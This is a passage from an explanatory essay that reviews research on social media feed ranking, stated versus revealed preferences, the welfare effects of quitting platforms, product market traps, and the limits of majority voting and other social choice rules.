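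Agan and colleagues next audited two parts of Facebook: the News Feed and People You May Know, which suggests new friends. Users react to posts in the News Feed fairly automatically, but they think more carefully about whom to add as a friend. The researchers found that the News Feed was less likely to show white users posts by their Black friends, and less likely to show Muslim users posts by their Hindu friends. They detected no such bias in People You May Know.

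The two products differ in ways other than how fast people use them, so the audits alone can't prove that haste caused the bias. The laboratory experiment is better evidence because participants were randomly assigned to rush or not. Facebook users also don't seem to have endorsed the pattern. When the researchers ranked posts by what users said they wanted to see, users saw less of their own group than when posts were ranked by engagement.

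### Ranking by stated preference

Asking people had a different effect when the groups were political. Milli and colleagues used their survey to build a third feed for each person from the ten tweets they most wanted out of about twenty. Its tweets were less angry, partisan and hostile than those in Twitter's ranked feed, and it left readers happier. But nearly all the drop in partisan tweets came from removing tweets by the other side. People saw fewer attacks on their own side and about as many on their opponents as in the ranked feed. Twitter's ranking had, if anything, broadened what people saw. Opponents wrote 16% of the political tweets it picked, compared with 11% in the chronological feed.

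Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's own political side may be a considered preference as well as a reflex, unlike the racial and religious bias on Facebook. But their pool of tweets was small, and half of it had already been selected for engagement. Users might have welcomed polite tweets from opponents if the pool had contained more of them.

Changing how ties were broken removed most of the problem. Users could give only three answers, so many tweets tied. If a user said yes to 14 of her 20 tweets, the researchers originally picked ten of the 14 at random. In a second version, they left out hostile tweets first. The user would still get ten tweets she had asked for, but across the sample, the second version contained much less hostility and no longer showed people more tweets from their own side than Twitter's two feeds did.

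If users had to give a separate answer for every tweet, a company would have to keep asking them. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2025) let people say once which values they want to see. A language model scores each post from 0 to 6 on each of 19 values, and the user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1. The software then ranks posts by their weighted total, just as X's software ranks them by a weighted total of predicted reactions.

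Suppose a woman gives caring a weight of 1, achievement a weight of −0.5 and everything else 0. A post about volunteers at a food bank that scores 5 for caring and 0 for achievement gets 5 points. A colleague's boast about how much he raised for the same food bank might score 4 for caring and 6 for achievement. It gets 4 − 3 = 1 point, so it appears much lower in her feed.

The researchers re-ranked X users' own feeds in this way and showed them next to X's version, without labels. In the first experiment, 141 people were asked which feed contained more of a value they held strongly, and they were right 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the second, 250 people set the weights themselves. They identified the feed that used their weights 73% of the time if they had changed one weight and 62% of the time if they had changed several. The order of posts in the re-ranked feeds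 had almost no relation to X's order.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues asked people whether they could recognise the feed they had requested, not whether they liked it better or would keep using it. But one of their results bears on the doubt, raised by the woman who wants to read about crime, about whether people want posts that express their own values. Among 47 people who could adjust all 19 weights, the settings had an average correlation of 0.39 with their stated values. People seem to want posts that express their own values, though the link is loose. The correlation may overstate that link, because participants had filled in a long questionnaire about their values just before they set the weights.

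If everyone used such controls, people might see only posts that agree with them. Ziv Epstein, who worked on both studies that used the 19 values, told 404 Media that he finds this prospect "very scary". Jahanbakhsh and colleagues propose, as one remedy, limiting how far anyone can turn a value up or down, so that nobody can filter it out completely.

### Living with a different feed

Researchers led by William Brady tested how people feel after weeks with a different ranking, which re-sorting a page of tweets can't show. They used Bluesky, where outsiders can build their own feeds. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes how they randomly gave 2,000 American users one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, and one was chronological.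 The third ranked constructive conversation higher, and toxic posts and people who post constantly lower.

Before the election, the engagement feed contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed, and after the election it contained nearly 80% more. Its users came to see their network as more hostile to the other party, but they did not post, like or share significantly more or less than users of the other feeds. After the election, users of the third feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed did. A company that looked only at likes and shares would have missed that difference. However, Bluesky's users lean left, and many of them may not have wanted to see outrage that November.

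In a larger experiment, users did not enjoy the improved feeds more. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months. They tested five rankings against the companies' own. One replaced political posts with others that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value, and another added news from reliable sources across the political spectrum.

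On average, the new rankings made people slightly less partisan. The gap between how warmly they felt towards their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. People spent 22 seconds less a day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X, so X's own ranking apparently didn't maximize the time people spent there.

But people also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. Most of this decline came from two of the five rankings, one that added news and one that showed posts contradicting stereotypes about the parties. Stray and colleagues suggest that bad news is upsetting, that people dislike seeing their preconceptions challenged, and that the new posts may have displaced ones they valued. The ranking that added news also produced one of the two clearest reductions in partisan hostility, so a feed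 can be slightly better for a country's politics while being slightly less pleasant to read. But the other clear reduction came from a ranking that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones, and its users did not report significantly worse experiences. All these effects are small, partly because the extension worked only on desktop computers and most people use social media on their phones.

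### When the feed changes the person

All the comparisons so far assume that what people want, or whom they follow, is settled before the feed is ranked. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) give reason to doubt that in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American X users to the ranked or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 76% had been using the default ranked feed and 24% had switched to the chronological one.

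Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one increased engagement. At the end, 82% of the users who switched were using X at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching also made users' political opinions more conservative. They were 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, and 4.7 points more likely to share Republican priorities such as immigration and crime. On an index combining all the questions about policy and current events, they moved 0.12 standard deviations to the right. Switching had no detectable effect on which party they supported or how much they disliked the other one.

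Moving people from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect on their opinions. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because the ranked feed had introduced users to conservative activists, and some users followed them and kept seeing their posts after the ranking was switched off. The results may also be lopsided because people who had deliberately chosen the chronological feed differ from everyone else in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

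If the first explanation is right, the ranking influenced which accounts appear in a person's chronological feed, so that feed is a poor record of what they would have chosen without the ranking. Audits that use such a feed as their baseline may then understate the ranking's influence, as Milli and colleagues acknowledge about their own audit. If seven weeks of a feed can change someone's view of a war, several years may well change what they say they want to read.

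### Surveys and "show me less" buttons

Companies only occasionally ask users what they want. A company can ask a few users whether they were glad to see a post, then train a model to predict everyone else's answers from the kind of post and users' reactions to it. It can add the predicted answer to a post's score, just as it would a predicted like. The predictions will be misleading if people who answer surveys want different things from people who ignore them.

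A company learns a good deal when a user presses a button such as "not interested". But most people who dislike a post just scroll on, so the company learns almost nothing when a user doesn't press it.

Smitha Milli, Luca Belli and Moritz Hardt have proposed trusting one such signal, which they call an anchor, and using it to interpret all the others. They tested this at Twitter, with the "See less often" option as the anchor. Their full model handles many kinds of behaviour at once, but this simplified example uses two. Suppose users never pick "See less often" for a tweet they want, and pick it for 1 in 100 of those they don't want.

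| What users did | How often they also picked "See less often" | Share of these tweets they didn't want |
|---|---|---|
| Liked the tweet | 0.05% | 5% |
| Replied to the tweet | 0.4% | 40% |

We get the last column by dividing the middle one by 1%. The company would conclude that a like is good evidence that someone wanted a tweet and a reply is not, and it could weight them accordingly. Even if it didn't know the 1% figure, it could tell that a tweet someone had replied to was eight times as likely to be unwanted as one they had liked.

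The calculation estimates the share of tweets that people don't want from how often they pick "See less often". It works only if people who don't want a tweet are equally likely to pick that option whether they liked the tweet, replied to it or did neither. Someone angry enough to reply may also be more likely to use the option. If such people used it for 2 unwanted tweets in 100 instead of 1, the true share of unwanted tweets among those with replies would be 20%, not 40%. The method also can't establish which signal the company should trust. Someone has to assume that picking "See less often" reflects what a user wants and that continuing to watch may not, which is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann described.

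### Can people's answers be trusted?

Someone who spends his evenings watching street fights may tell a researcher that he wants more science, because people like to think well of themselves. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, tried to avoid this bias by asking people to design a feed for somebody else.

Researchers gave Americans aged 18 to 24 one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. Then each person divided ten coins among eight posts of the same types, according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. People gave more coins to posts from reliable sources but did not react to them more. The researchers interviewed 20 people who had reacted to an unreliable type of post but then gave that type at most one coin. Each interviewee picked one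 of three imaginary young people (a liberal activist, an undecided voter or a conservative) and arranged a feed for them from fifteen posts, leaving out any they thought unsuitable.

The interviewees put trustworthy sources at the top. The feeds they arranged resembled a ranking by likes, comments and shares less than randomly shuffled feeds did, but had about as much variety of political opinion as that ranking. In Milli and colleagues' survey, by contrast, ranking tweets by what people wanted for themselves left fewer tweets from the opposing political side.

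People designing a feed for someone else aren't tempted to flatter themselves, but they may instead pick what they think a young voter ought to read. That could explain the political variety. The sample was also tiny, and the researchers had excluded people who showed no gap between what they did and what they said. Their test for a gap was easy to meet, because with ten coins to spread over eight posts, giving a post one coin is close to average and hardly a rejection.

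The tweets that people said they wanted are better evidence that they answer honestly. People trying to look high-minded would presumably have rejected tweets that attack the other side, yet about as many of these attacks remained when Milli and colleagues ranked tweets by what people said they wanted. This suggests that surveys don't collect only pious answers, but also that asking people what they want may not be enough to make feeds kinder.

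People's honest answers about what they want to see can still be a poor guide to what they get out of a post. A woman may say truthfully that she doesn't want celebrity gossip, then read it on the bus and arrive at work in a better mood. A hedonist would say the feed should show it to her. She may also have given her answer with as little thought as she gives to a click, since someone rating twenty tweets in a row doesn't think much about each one. Stated preferences like these may differ from the ones people would have after reflection.

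The people whom Gauthier and colleagues moved to the ranked feed had gone out of their way to avoid it, but they used X more once they had it. They may have been wrong about what they would enjoy, or they may have found it harder to stop. Their reported life satisfaction did not change detectably, so it does not show which explanation is right.

Replies are also hard to interpret because people sometimes write them out of a sense of duty. A nurse who sees a false claim about vaccines may spend ten minutes correcting it because she thinks somebody should, a motive Sen called commitment. If X treats her reply as a request for more such posts, it mistakes what she wants. But if she then picks "See less often" and X hides all such posts, she loses the chance to do something she considers worthwhile, even though she never enjoyed it.

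## Are people better off with the social media they choose to use?

Someone can prefer one feed to another and still be better off with neither. To find out whether people benefit from social media at all, economists usually try to estimate how much money it is worth to them. Because the platforms are free, researchers offer people money to stop using them.

### What people charge to quit

Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019), in *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, asked a representative sample of American Facebook users in 2016, and again in 2017, whether they would rather keep Facebook or give it up for a month in return for a sum that varied from $1 to $1,000. The researchers promised to pick one in every 200 respondents and carry out their choice, paying at the end of the month if the person had stayed off Facebook. Anyone willing to quit for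 $60 therefore had good reason to accept an offer of $60.

The share of people who refuse each sum gives a demand curve for Facebook. The median user wanted about $48 to give it up in 2016 and $38 in 2017, although the samples were too small to establish that the value had fallen. Because users pay nothing, economists count the whole amount as consumer surplus. Gross domestic product, which adds up what an economy produces at market prices, misses nearly all of this surplus, and Brynjolfsson and his co-authors wanted a measure that included it.

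In a separate survey with no money at stake, the median American internet user wanted $322 to go without all social media for a year, and $17,530 to go without search engines. That $322 is less than the value of a year of Facebook alone at either of the prices above. Some respondents may hardly have used social media, but the gap is still a reason to treat all these sums as rough.

The researchers also ran a laboratory study with students in Europe, who wanted a median of €97 to give up Facebook for a month, nothing for Twitter, and €536 for WhatsApp. In interviews, the students explained that they relied on WhatsApp to coordinate with family, friends and classmates. The €536 is therefore the price of leaving while everyone else stays. If all those people had moved to another messaging app, a student might have given up WhatsApp for very little. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that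 their valuations can leave out harm to other people, harm to their own health that users don't fully appreciate, and the effects of being locked in.

### Switching off a campus

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much a platform is worth to its users compared with nobody having it. They recruited American college students in the summer of 2023 and asked them about going four weeks without TikTok or Instagram. Their main results come from 371 TikTok users, 235 Instagram users, and some students who used only one of the platforms or neither.

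The experiment had three steps, after a practice round about Uber.

1. Each user said how much money they would need to deactivate their own account while everyone else carried on as usual. They did this by accepting or refusing a series of offers. A computer would then draw a sum at random. If a selected student had asked for less than that sum, the researchers would pay the full sum, and otherwise the student would keep the account and get nothing. A student who would quit for $50 had no reason to ask for $80, because asking for more could not raise the payment and could make her miss an offer of $60.
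2. The researchers described a much larger study, which they would run at the student's university if they could recruit more than two-thirds of its students. They asked how much the student would need to quit if they had also offered all the other participants money to quit.
3. Finally, the researchers asked students to imagine deciding for everyone. One participant, chosen at random, would either leave things as they were or have all participants, including themselves, deactivate their accounts. The others would receive just enough money to make up for their loss. Students who wanted everyone off said how much money they would give up to get it, and students who didn't said how much they would need to agree to it. If the student who made the decision went back to the app early, the researchers would end the study for everyone.

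| What students valued, on average, for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping their own account while others keep theirs | $55 | $47 |
| Keeping their own account when others have offers to quit | $39 | $37 |
| Everyone keeping their accounts (users only) | −$24 | −$6 |
| Everyone keeping their accounts (non-users included) | −$43 | −$9 |

92% of TikTok users wanted to be paid to quit alone, but 60% would pay to have everyone quit, including themselves. Only 46% of Instagram users would pay to have everyone quit, and the median user slightly preferred to keep things as they were.

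One student could consistently give all of these answers. Suppose her valuations match the TikTok averages, and set the value to her of a campus where nobody uses TikTok at $0. A campus where everyone uses it, including her, is then worth −$24 to her. She would need $55 to quit alone, so being the only one without it is worth $55 less, or −$79.

| | Other students use TikTok | Other students have quit |
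|---|---|---|
| She uses TikTok | −$24 | $39 |
| She doesn't | −$79 | $0 |

She is better off using TikTok whatever the other students do, by $55 if they use it and by $39 if they don't. But if every student reasons this way, each ends up at −$24, when each could have been at zero if they had all stayed off. The prisoners in Sen's example are in the same position when each confesses. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, in which a person chooses to use a product but would be better off if nobody did.

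Consumer surplus is the difference between the two figures in the first column. It correctly reflects that the student prefers using TikTok to being the only one without it. But she never had the option of a campus without TikTok, so her use of the app is not evidence of whether she would prefer one. Like the man who hands his wallet to a robber, she picks the best of the options other people have left her.

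The trap depends on people being worse off without TikTok when others have it. Students who don't use TikTok appear to be worse off in this way, since on average they would pay $65 to have the users on their campus quit. This is close to the $79 loss calculated above for a user who leaves alone, although people who avoid TikTok may also dislike it for other reasons.

A company can also raise the standard measure of consumer surplus by making life worse for people who don't have its product. If being the only student without TikTok were worth −$99 instead of −$79, users would want $75 to quit. Measured surplus would rise by $20 a head, though nobody would be better off. Bursztyn and his co-authors mention the iPhone, which shows messages from Android phones in green bubbles, making it obvious who doesn't own one. In the policy brief *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel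 and colleagues (2026) argue that their results support restrictions on design features that make people more afraid of being left out.

### How strong is the evidence for a trap?

The researchers never recruited two-thirds of the students at any university, so they never carried out the larger study. They concede that their wording came close to deception. The results depend on whether students believed the larger study might happen. Instagram participants put the chance at 45% on average, and those who thought it more likely gave answers that were at least as negative. Still, each student had little chance of deciding for the whole campus, and so risked almost nothing by answering carelessly.

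The different scales might also exaggerate the fall from $55 to −$24, because students could give negative values only in the third step. Bursztyn and colleagues checked this by assuming that the 8% of TikTok users who would quit alone for nothing valued their accounts at −$210. The average for quitting alone was still $38, so the difference in scales can't explain the change of sign.

Students might have answered as they did because they dislike technology companies or seeing other people on their phones. To test this, the researchers asked another group the same questions about navigation apps such as Google Maps, which people can stop using without feeling excluded. The average value fell between the first step and the third but stayed well above zero. General dislike may therefore explain part of the drop for TikTok and Instagram, but probably not most of it.

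It is unclear how far the results apply to people outside the study. Only 57% of the TikTok users who began the survey agreed to take part in a deactivation study, and 32% of those who refused mentioned fear of missing out. People who refused for that reason may well value TikTok more than those who took part. Among Instagram users, even 39% of those who refused said they would prefer to live in a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of participants.

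When asked the same question about TikTok, only 33% of its users said they would prefer to live in a world without it, far fewer than the 60% who would pay to have everyone on campus quit for four weeks. Perhaps many of them would enjoy a month's break if their friends took it too, but don't want TikTok to disappear. If so, the experiment is good evidence that most of these users wanted a shared break and that a substantial minority were in a trap, but weaker evidence that most of them wished TikTok did not exist.

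When the researchers asked users who preferred a world without the platform why they still used it, 76% of those on Instagram and 40% of those on TikTok mentioned missing out or being left out. A third of the TikTok users in this group described it as addictive. The student in the table above reasons well and is still trapped, so a trap doesn't require weakness of will. But many people also use social media more than they think they should.

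### How much use comes from poor self-control?

*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes an experiment that the three economists ran in 2020 and first published in 2022. About 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The economists split addiction into two parts that they could measure separately: habit, where using something today makes a person want more of it later, and poor self-control, where people plan to use less and then don't.

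To measure habit, researchers paid some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of the apps over three weeks. Those participants used the apps 56 minutes (39%) less a day. Six weeks after the payments stopped, they were still using them 12 minutes less a day than participants who weren't paid. If habit played no part, their use should have returned to normal when the payments ended.

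The economists measured self-control by letting some participants set daily time limits for each app, which took effect the next day. A person who can put the phone down whenever she likes has no use for such a limit, since it can only stop her from doing something she might want to do. The limits were optional, but 89% of these participants set one, and access to the limits cut average use by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. Participants were also willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks. The people in the Amsterdam snack experiment had no such way to hold themselves to their plans.

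The economists then used these results to model how people decide how long to spend online. They estimate that, without self-control problems, participants would have used the apps for 48 fewer minutes a day, a 31% reduction and more than twice the direct effect of the limits. Some participants could override their limits immediately, so the limits probably left some unwanted use in place. In the model, habit also worsens the problem, because giving in today makes it harder to resist tomorrow. The estimate depends on those assumptions, and it is an average of very different people. Poor self-control added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

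The sample may also differ from social media users today. The economists recruited people through Facebook advertisements at the start of the pandemic, before short videos had spread across most platforms. They guided participants through setting their limits, but people who have to find the option in a phone's settings rarely use it.

People can use social media too much and still be glad to have it. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cost each user about $4.62 over three weeks, or roughly $20 billion a year across the United States. They compare this with estimates that individual platforms provide between $50 billion and more than $300 billion of consumer surplus a year. On those figures, the loss from overuse offsets only a small part of the benefit.

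But the larger figures measure consumer surplus, which takes other people's use as given. If many users are in a trap, much of that apparent benefit is relief at not being left out. The two problems can also make each other worse. When one student stays online longer than she meant to, her friends have more reason to be there too, and they may form a habit themselves. The economists note that their model leaves out this interaction.

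### How people feel after quitting

Researchers can pay people to leave a platform and see how they feel, instead of asking them what it is worth. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. These users spent more time watching television alone and seeing family and friends. They knew less about the news, had less polarised political views and reported slightly greater well-being (0.09 standard deviations).

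After four weeks without Facebook, participants used it much less than before and would accept less money to give it up again. Perhaps they had overestimated how much they would miss it, in which case their original valuations were too high. They may also have lost the habit or found other ways to keep in touch, in which case Facebook had been worth more to them before they left. Either way, a price that falls after a month away is an awkward measure of how much people would lose by leaving permanently.

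Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues ran a far larger experiment before the 2020 presidential election, reported in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (2025). It included 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. The researchers offered 27% of them $150 to stay off it for six weeks. The rest, the control group, got $25 for staying off for just the first week.

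Because the control group was paid to quit briefly, everyone knew they were in a study about quitting, and people in both groups had similar reasons to give the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Since the control group also spent time away, the results measure the effect of five additional weeks off the platform. At the end, both groups reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious over the previous four weeks. Most of the control group were back on the platform daily by then.

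| | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in emotional state, in standard deviations | 0.060 | 0.041 |
| Where it would move a person at the 50th percentile | 52.4th | 51.6th |
| Improvement as a share of that from an average psychological treatment | 22% | 15% |

The average change across both platforms and all three feelings is about what we would see if 4 people in 100 said they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes".

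The Instagram result is statistically significant on its own, but not once the number of outcomes tested is taken into account. If quitting Instagram had no effect, a difference at least this large would turn up by chance about 1.6% of the time, well within the usual limit of 5%. But the researchers had planned to test 61 outcomes, most of them political, and about three of those would pass the 5% limit by luck even if quitting changed nothing. After the preregistered correction, the Instagram figure rose to 14%, and the researchers accept that it misses their threshold. A researcher who cared only about mood could reasonably use the uncorrected figure, though mood was not among the study's primary outcomes. The Facebook result easily meets the threshold with or without the correction.

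The Instagram effect was largest among women aged 18 to 24, at 0.111 standard deviations. This fits a common worry about the platform, but the researchers hadn't planned that comparison, and when enough subgroups are compared, one will usually stand out by chance.

Among participants who let the researchers track their apps, people who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps, and people who left Facebook spent about three-quarters of it that way. The experiment therefore compares Instagram with TikTok, YouTube and web browsing, and giving up all of them could have quite a different effect. Fewer than one in a hundred of the people Meta invited completed the study, which excluded anyone who valued the platform too highly to quit for $25 a week.

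In seven earlier trials lasting at least a week, the average improvement was 0.11 standard deviations, with results ranging from 0.02 to 0.47. The largest result came from a trial of only 140 people. Small trials often produce large effects by chance, so the true effect of leaving one platform could well be closer to the smaller figures from 2020.

### High prices and small changes in mood

People ask for about $50 to leave a platform for a month, but those who leave feel slightly better, if anything. The product market trap alone doesn't explain this. In these trials, each person quit while nearly everyone they knew stayed, which is the worst position in the trap. If being left out were as unpleasant as students expect, people who quit alone should feel worse.

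People may overestimate how much they would miss social media. The lower valuations after the 2018 experiment suggest this, as does the evidence that people forecast their own happiness poorly. Or they may care about things that three questions about mood can't measure. The people who quit Facebook in 2018 knew less about the news, and someone else might miss a cousin's wedding photographs or a party invitation. A desire theorist would count these as losses, while a hedonist would conclude that many people spend time and attention on something that does them little good.

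The conflict is also smaller than it first appears, because $50 a month is not much for something people use every day. When Allcott, Gentzkow and Song offered participants $2.50 an hour to use the apps less, they cut their time by 39%. More than a third of that time was apparently worth less than $2.50 an hour to them, although they would have wanted far more to give up the last few minutes, when they check their messages. Even a modest mistake about their own feelings could turn a gain of that size into a loss.

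None of the deactivation trials can show how people would feel if everyone quit together. The closest evidence comes from Facebook's early years, when it opened to American colleges one at a time. Allcott and colleagues cite a study by Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin, who found that students' mental health worsened by 0.085 standard deviations when Facebook reached their college. That estimate includes the effects of classmates' use, which the later trials hold constant. But Facebook had no news feed in 2004, so the study can't establish how TikTok affects students on a campus today.

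A student who wants everyone to use less social media can't achieve that by using less herself. Some American parents have dealt with a similar problem through a pledge called Wait Until 8th. Families promise not to give their children smartphones until at least the end of eighth grade, but the promise takes effect only once ten families with children in the same grade have signed. Parents who buy a phone only because every other child has one make the same purchase as parents who are keen to buy one, but only the reluctant parents have a reason to sign. A similar pledge to leave TikTok might not hold by itself. By Bursztyn's figures, the average student would still want $39 to stay off after the others had been asked to leave, so students would be tempted to go back.

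## How much of what voters want does a majority vote record?

A majority vote records which side each voter is on but not how much the outcome matters to them. For example, students who can't quit TikTok individually could vote on quitting together. Based on Bursztyn and colleagues' experiment, they would probably vote to quit TikTok but keep Instagram. Yet Instagram users would also have been slightly better off on average if everyone had quit, because those who wanted a shared break cared more about it than the others cared about staying.

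Suppose every voter knows which option is better for them and votes for it. Real voters make mistakes, and some vote to express loyalty or anger, but assuming ideal voters lets us isolate the information lost in counting the votes.

### The case for majority rule

With only two options, majority rule has a strong claim to be the fair way to decide. The American mathematician Kenneth May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that it is the only rule that meets four conditions. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, they are roughly these:

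- The rule gives a result for every possible combination of votes.
- It treats all voters alike, so if two people swap ballots, the result stays the same.
- It treats both options alike, so if everyone switches sides, the result switches too.
- Gaining votes never hurts an option, and if there is a tie, one person changing sides is enough to break it.

The proof assumes that all voters count alike, so only the number of votes on each side can matter. Suppose 50 people vote each way. If everyone switches sides, the result has to reverse. But the numbers are unchanged, so the result also has to stay the same, which is possible only if it is a tie. If one person then changes sides, the tie breaks in favour of the option they switched to, and further switches in the same direction can't undo that. So the option with more votes always wins.

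Other rules break at least one of the conditions. A two-thirds requirement for amending a constitution favours leaving it alone, and a company that gives shareholders one vote per share treats its voters unequally.

May's conditions concern fairness, but the political scientists Douglas Rae and Michael Taylor argued for majority rule on welfare grounds. Suppose each voter gets a benefit of 1 if the result matches their vote and 0 if it doesn't, and is equally likely to favour either option. Majority rule then gives every voter the highest expected benefit. For example, if three people decide independently, each gets her way unless both of the others disagree with her, so she gets it 75% of the time. If a proposal needed all three votes to pass, she would always get her way when she opposed it but only a quarter of the time when she supported it, or 62.5% of the time overall.

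### When the losers care more

Rae and Taylor's argument assumes that the result matters equally to everyone. Suppose a town of 100 people votes on sending lorries down a residential street. The change would save 51 of them a little time, worth 1 unit of welfare each, while the 49 who live on the street would each lose 10 units through noise and lost sleep. The proposal passes by 51 votes to 49, and total welfare falls by 439 units (490 − 51). If the people on the street would lose 1,000 units each, everyone would still vote the same way, but total welfare would fall by 48,949 units.

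A majority vote can reduce total welfare because its result depends on the median voter's preference rather than the average voter's gain or loss. In this town the median resident gains 1 and the average resident loses 4.39. Close votes are the most likely to go wrong in this way. After a 51–49 vote, the losing side's option would have been better overall if its supporters cared 5% more on average than the winners. After a 60–40 vote they would have to care more than 1.5 times as much, and after an 80–20 vote more than four times.

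Pivato (2014) shows that if people's utilities come from certain plausible random processes, a majority in a large population will very probably choose the option with the highest total utility. Roughly speaking, both sides have passionate and lukewarm voters, and the differences in intensity average out.

This argument is persuasive when a city votes on what colour to paint a bridge, but much less so when a decision mostly harms one group, such as people who live on a particular street or speak a minority language. Their shared situation gives them a lot at stake and also leads them all to vote the same way. If everyone else outvotes them year after year, their losses never average out.

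Brighouse and Fleurbaey, a philosopher and an economist, would give people voting power in proportion to their stakes. If each person on the street had ten votes, the lorry proposal would lose by 490 to 51. In 2010 they showed that votes weighted in this way maximise total utility. Rae and Taylor's result is the special case where everyone's stakes are equal. Brighouse and Fleurbaey usually don't count strong feelings as a reason for extra power, and they accept equal votes in important political elections because they consider citizens' stakes comparable. In other decisions, somebody has to find out what the stakes are, since many people would claim to be badly affected if that gave them ten votes.

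### More than two options

With three options, the majority may not have a consistent preference at all. Suppose three councillors rank three uses for an empty site.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Park | Library | Car park |
| Ben | Car park | Park | Library |
| Cara | Library | Car park | Park |

Ann and Ben prefer the park to the library, Ann and Cara prefer the library to the car park, and Ben and Cara prefer the car park to the park. Whatever the council builds, two of the three councillors would have preferred one of the alternatives. The Marquis de Condorcet described this kind of cycle in majority preferences in 1785.

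Whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the result. If the council first votes between the park and the library, the park wins and then loses to the car park. If it starts with the library and the car park, the library wins and then loses to the park. Each councillor would pass Afriat's test, but a shopper who chose in circles as the council does would fail it. A group of consistent people can therefore make choices that fit no ranking.

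The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014), he looked for a procedure that would turn individual rankings into a ranking for the group. When there are at least three options, no procedure can do all of these things:

- accept any combination of individual rankings
- always produce a ranking and never a circle
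- rank one option above another whenever everyone does
- avoid giving one person's preferences the final say on everything
- compare any two options using only how people rank those two

Many voting methods fail on the last point. In a Borda count with three options, a first place earns two points, a second place one and a third place none. Suppose three voters rank the options park, library, car park, and two rank them library, car park, park. The library wins with 7 points to the park's 6. If the two voters then decide that the car park is the worst option, the park gets 8 points and beats the library, though nobody has changed their mind about whether the park or the library is better.

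This is not obviously a fault. Someone who ranks the park below the car park may well dislike it more than someone who ranks it second, so the position of the car park is weak evidence of how strongly people feel. Arrow excluded this evidence on purpose, because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. Anyone who agrees with him can't say that the town with the lorries lost 439, or even that it lost anything overall. Sen later extended Arrow's framework to allow comparisons between people.

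### How large can the loss be?

Computer scientists have mostly assumed that utilities can be added up, and asked how much welfare a group loses if its voting rule uses only rankings. In 2006 Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced a measure of this loss called distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable total welfare to the total welfare of the option a rule picks.

If nothing limits how much people can care, distortion is unbounded. Suppose 51 voters each get 1 unit of welfare from option A and none from B, while 49 voters each get none from A and *x* units from B. A wins the majority vote, but B would have produced 49*x*/51 times as much welfare, and that ratio grows without limit as *x* increases.

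Researchers therefore often require each voter's utilities to add up to one across all the options. Suppose the 51 voters who chose A value both options at almost 0.5, and the 49 who chose B value B at 1 and A at 0. A then provides a total utility of about 25.5, while B would have provided about 74.5, or 2.92 times as much. The ratio approaches 3 as the vote approaches a tie, as Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2021) explain in *Distortion in Social Choice Problems*.

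The loss can be much larger with more options. Under plurality voting, the option with the most first choices wins. With *m* options and *n* voters, at least *n*/*m* voters put the winner first. Each of them values it at 1/*m* or more, because a voter's favourite is worth at least as much to them as their average option, which is worth 1/*m*. The winner's total value is therefore at least *n*/*m*². No option can have a total value above *n*, so the distortion is at most *m*².

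Other rules that always name a single winner can't do much better. Anshelevich and colleagues describe a kind of election in which all of them do badly. Suppose 80 people rank ten options, and eight of the options get ten first-place votes each. Nobody ranks the other two, Y and Z, first, but half the voters rank Y second and half rank Z second. Suppose the rule picks A, one of the eight, whose supporters rank Z second.

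- A's ten supporters may hardly care who wins and value all ten options at 0.1, while nobody else values A at all. A then provides 1 in total.
- The 40 people who rank Y second may value it as much as their first choice, at 0.5. Y would then provide 21, including 1 from A's supporters.

A rule that favoured popular second choices would not solve the problem, because nothing in the rankings supports picking Y over Z. If everyone else who ranks Z second cares only about their first choice, Z also provides just 1.

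By this worst-case standard, plurality does about as well as any rule that picks a winner without using chance, even though it counts only first choices. The Borda count's distortion is unbounded because it can elect an option that nobody ranks first, which has no value to anyone if people care only about their favourite.

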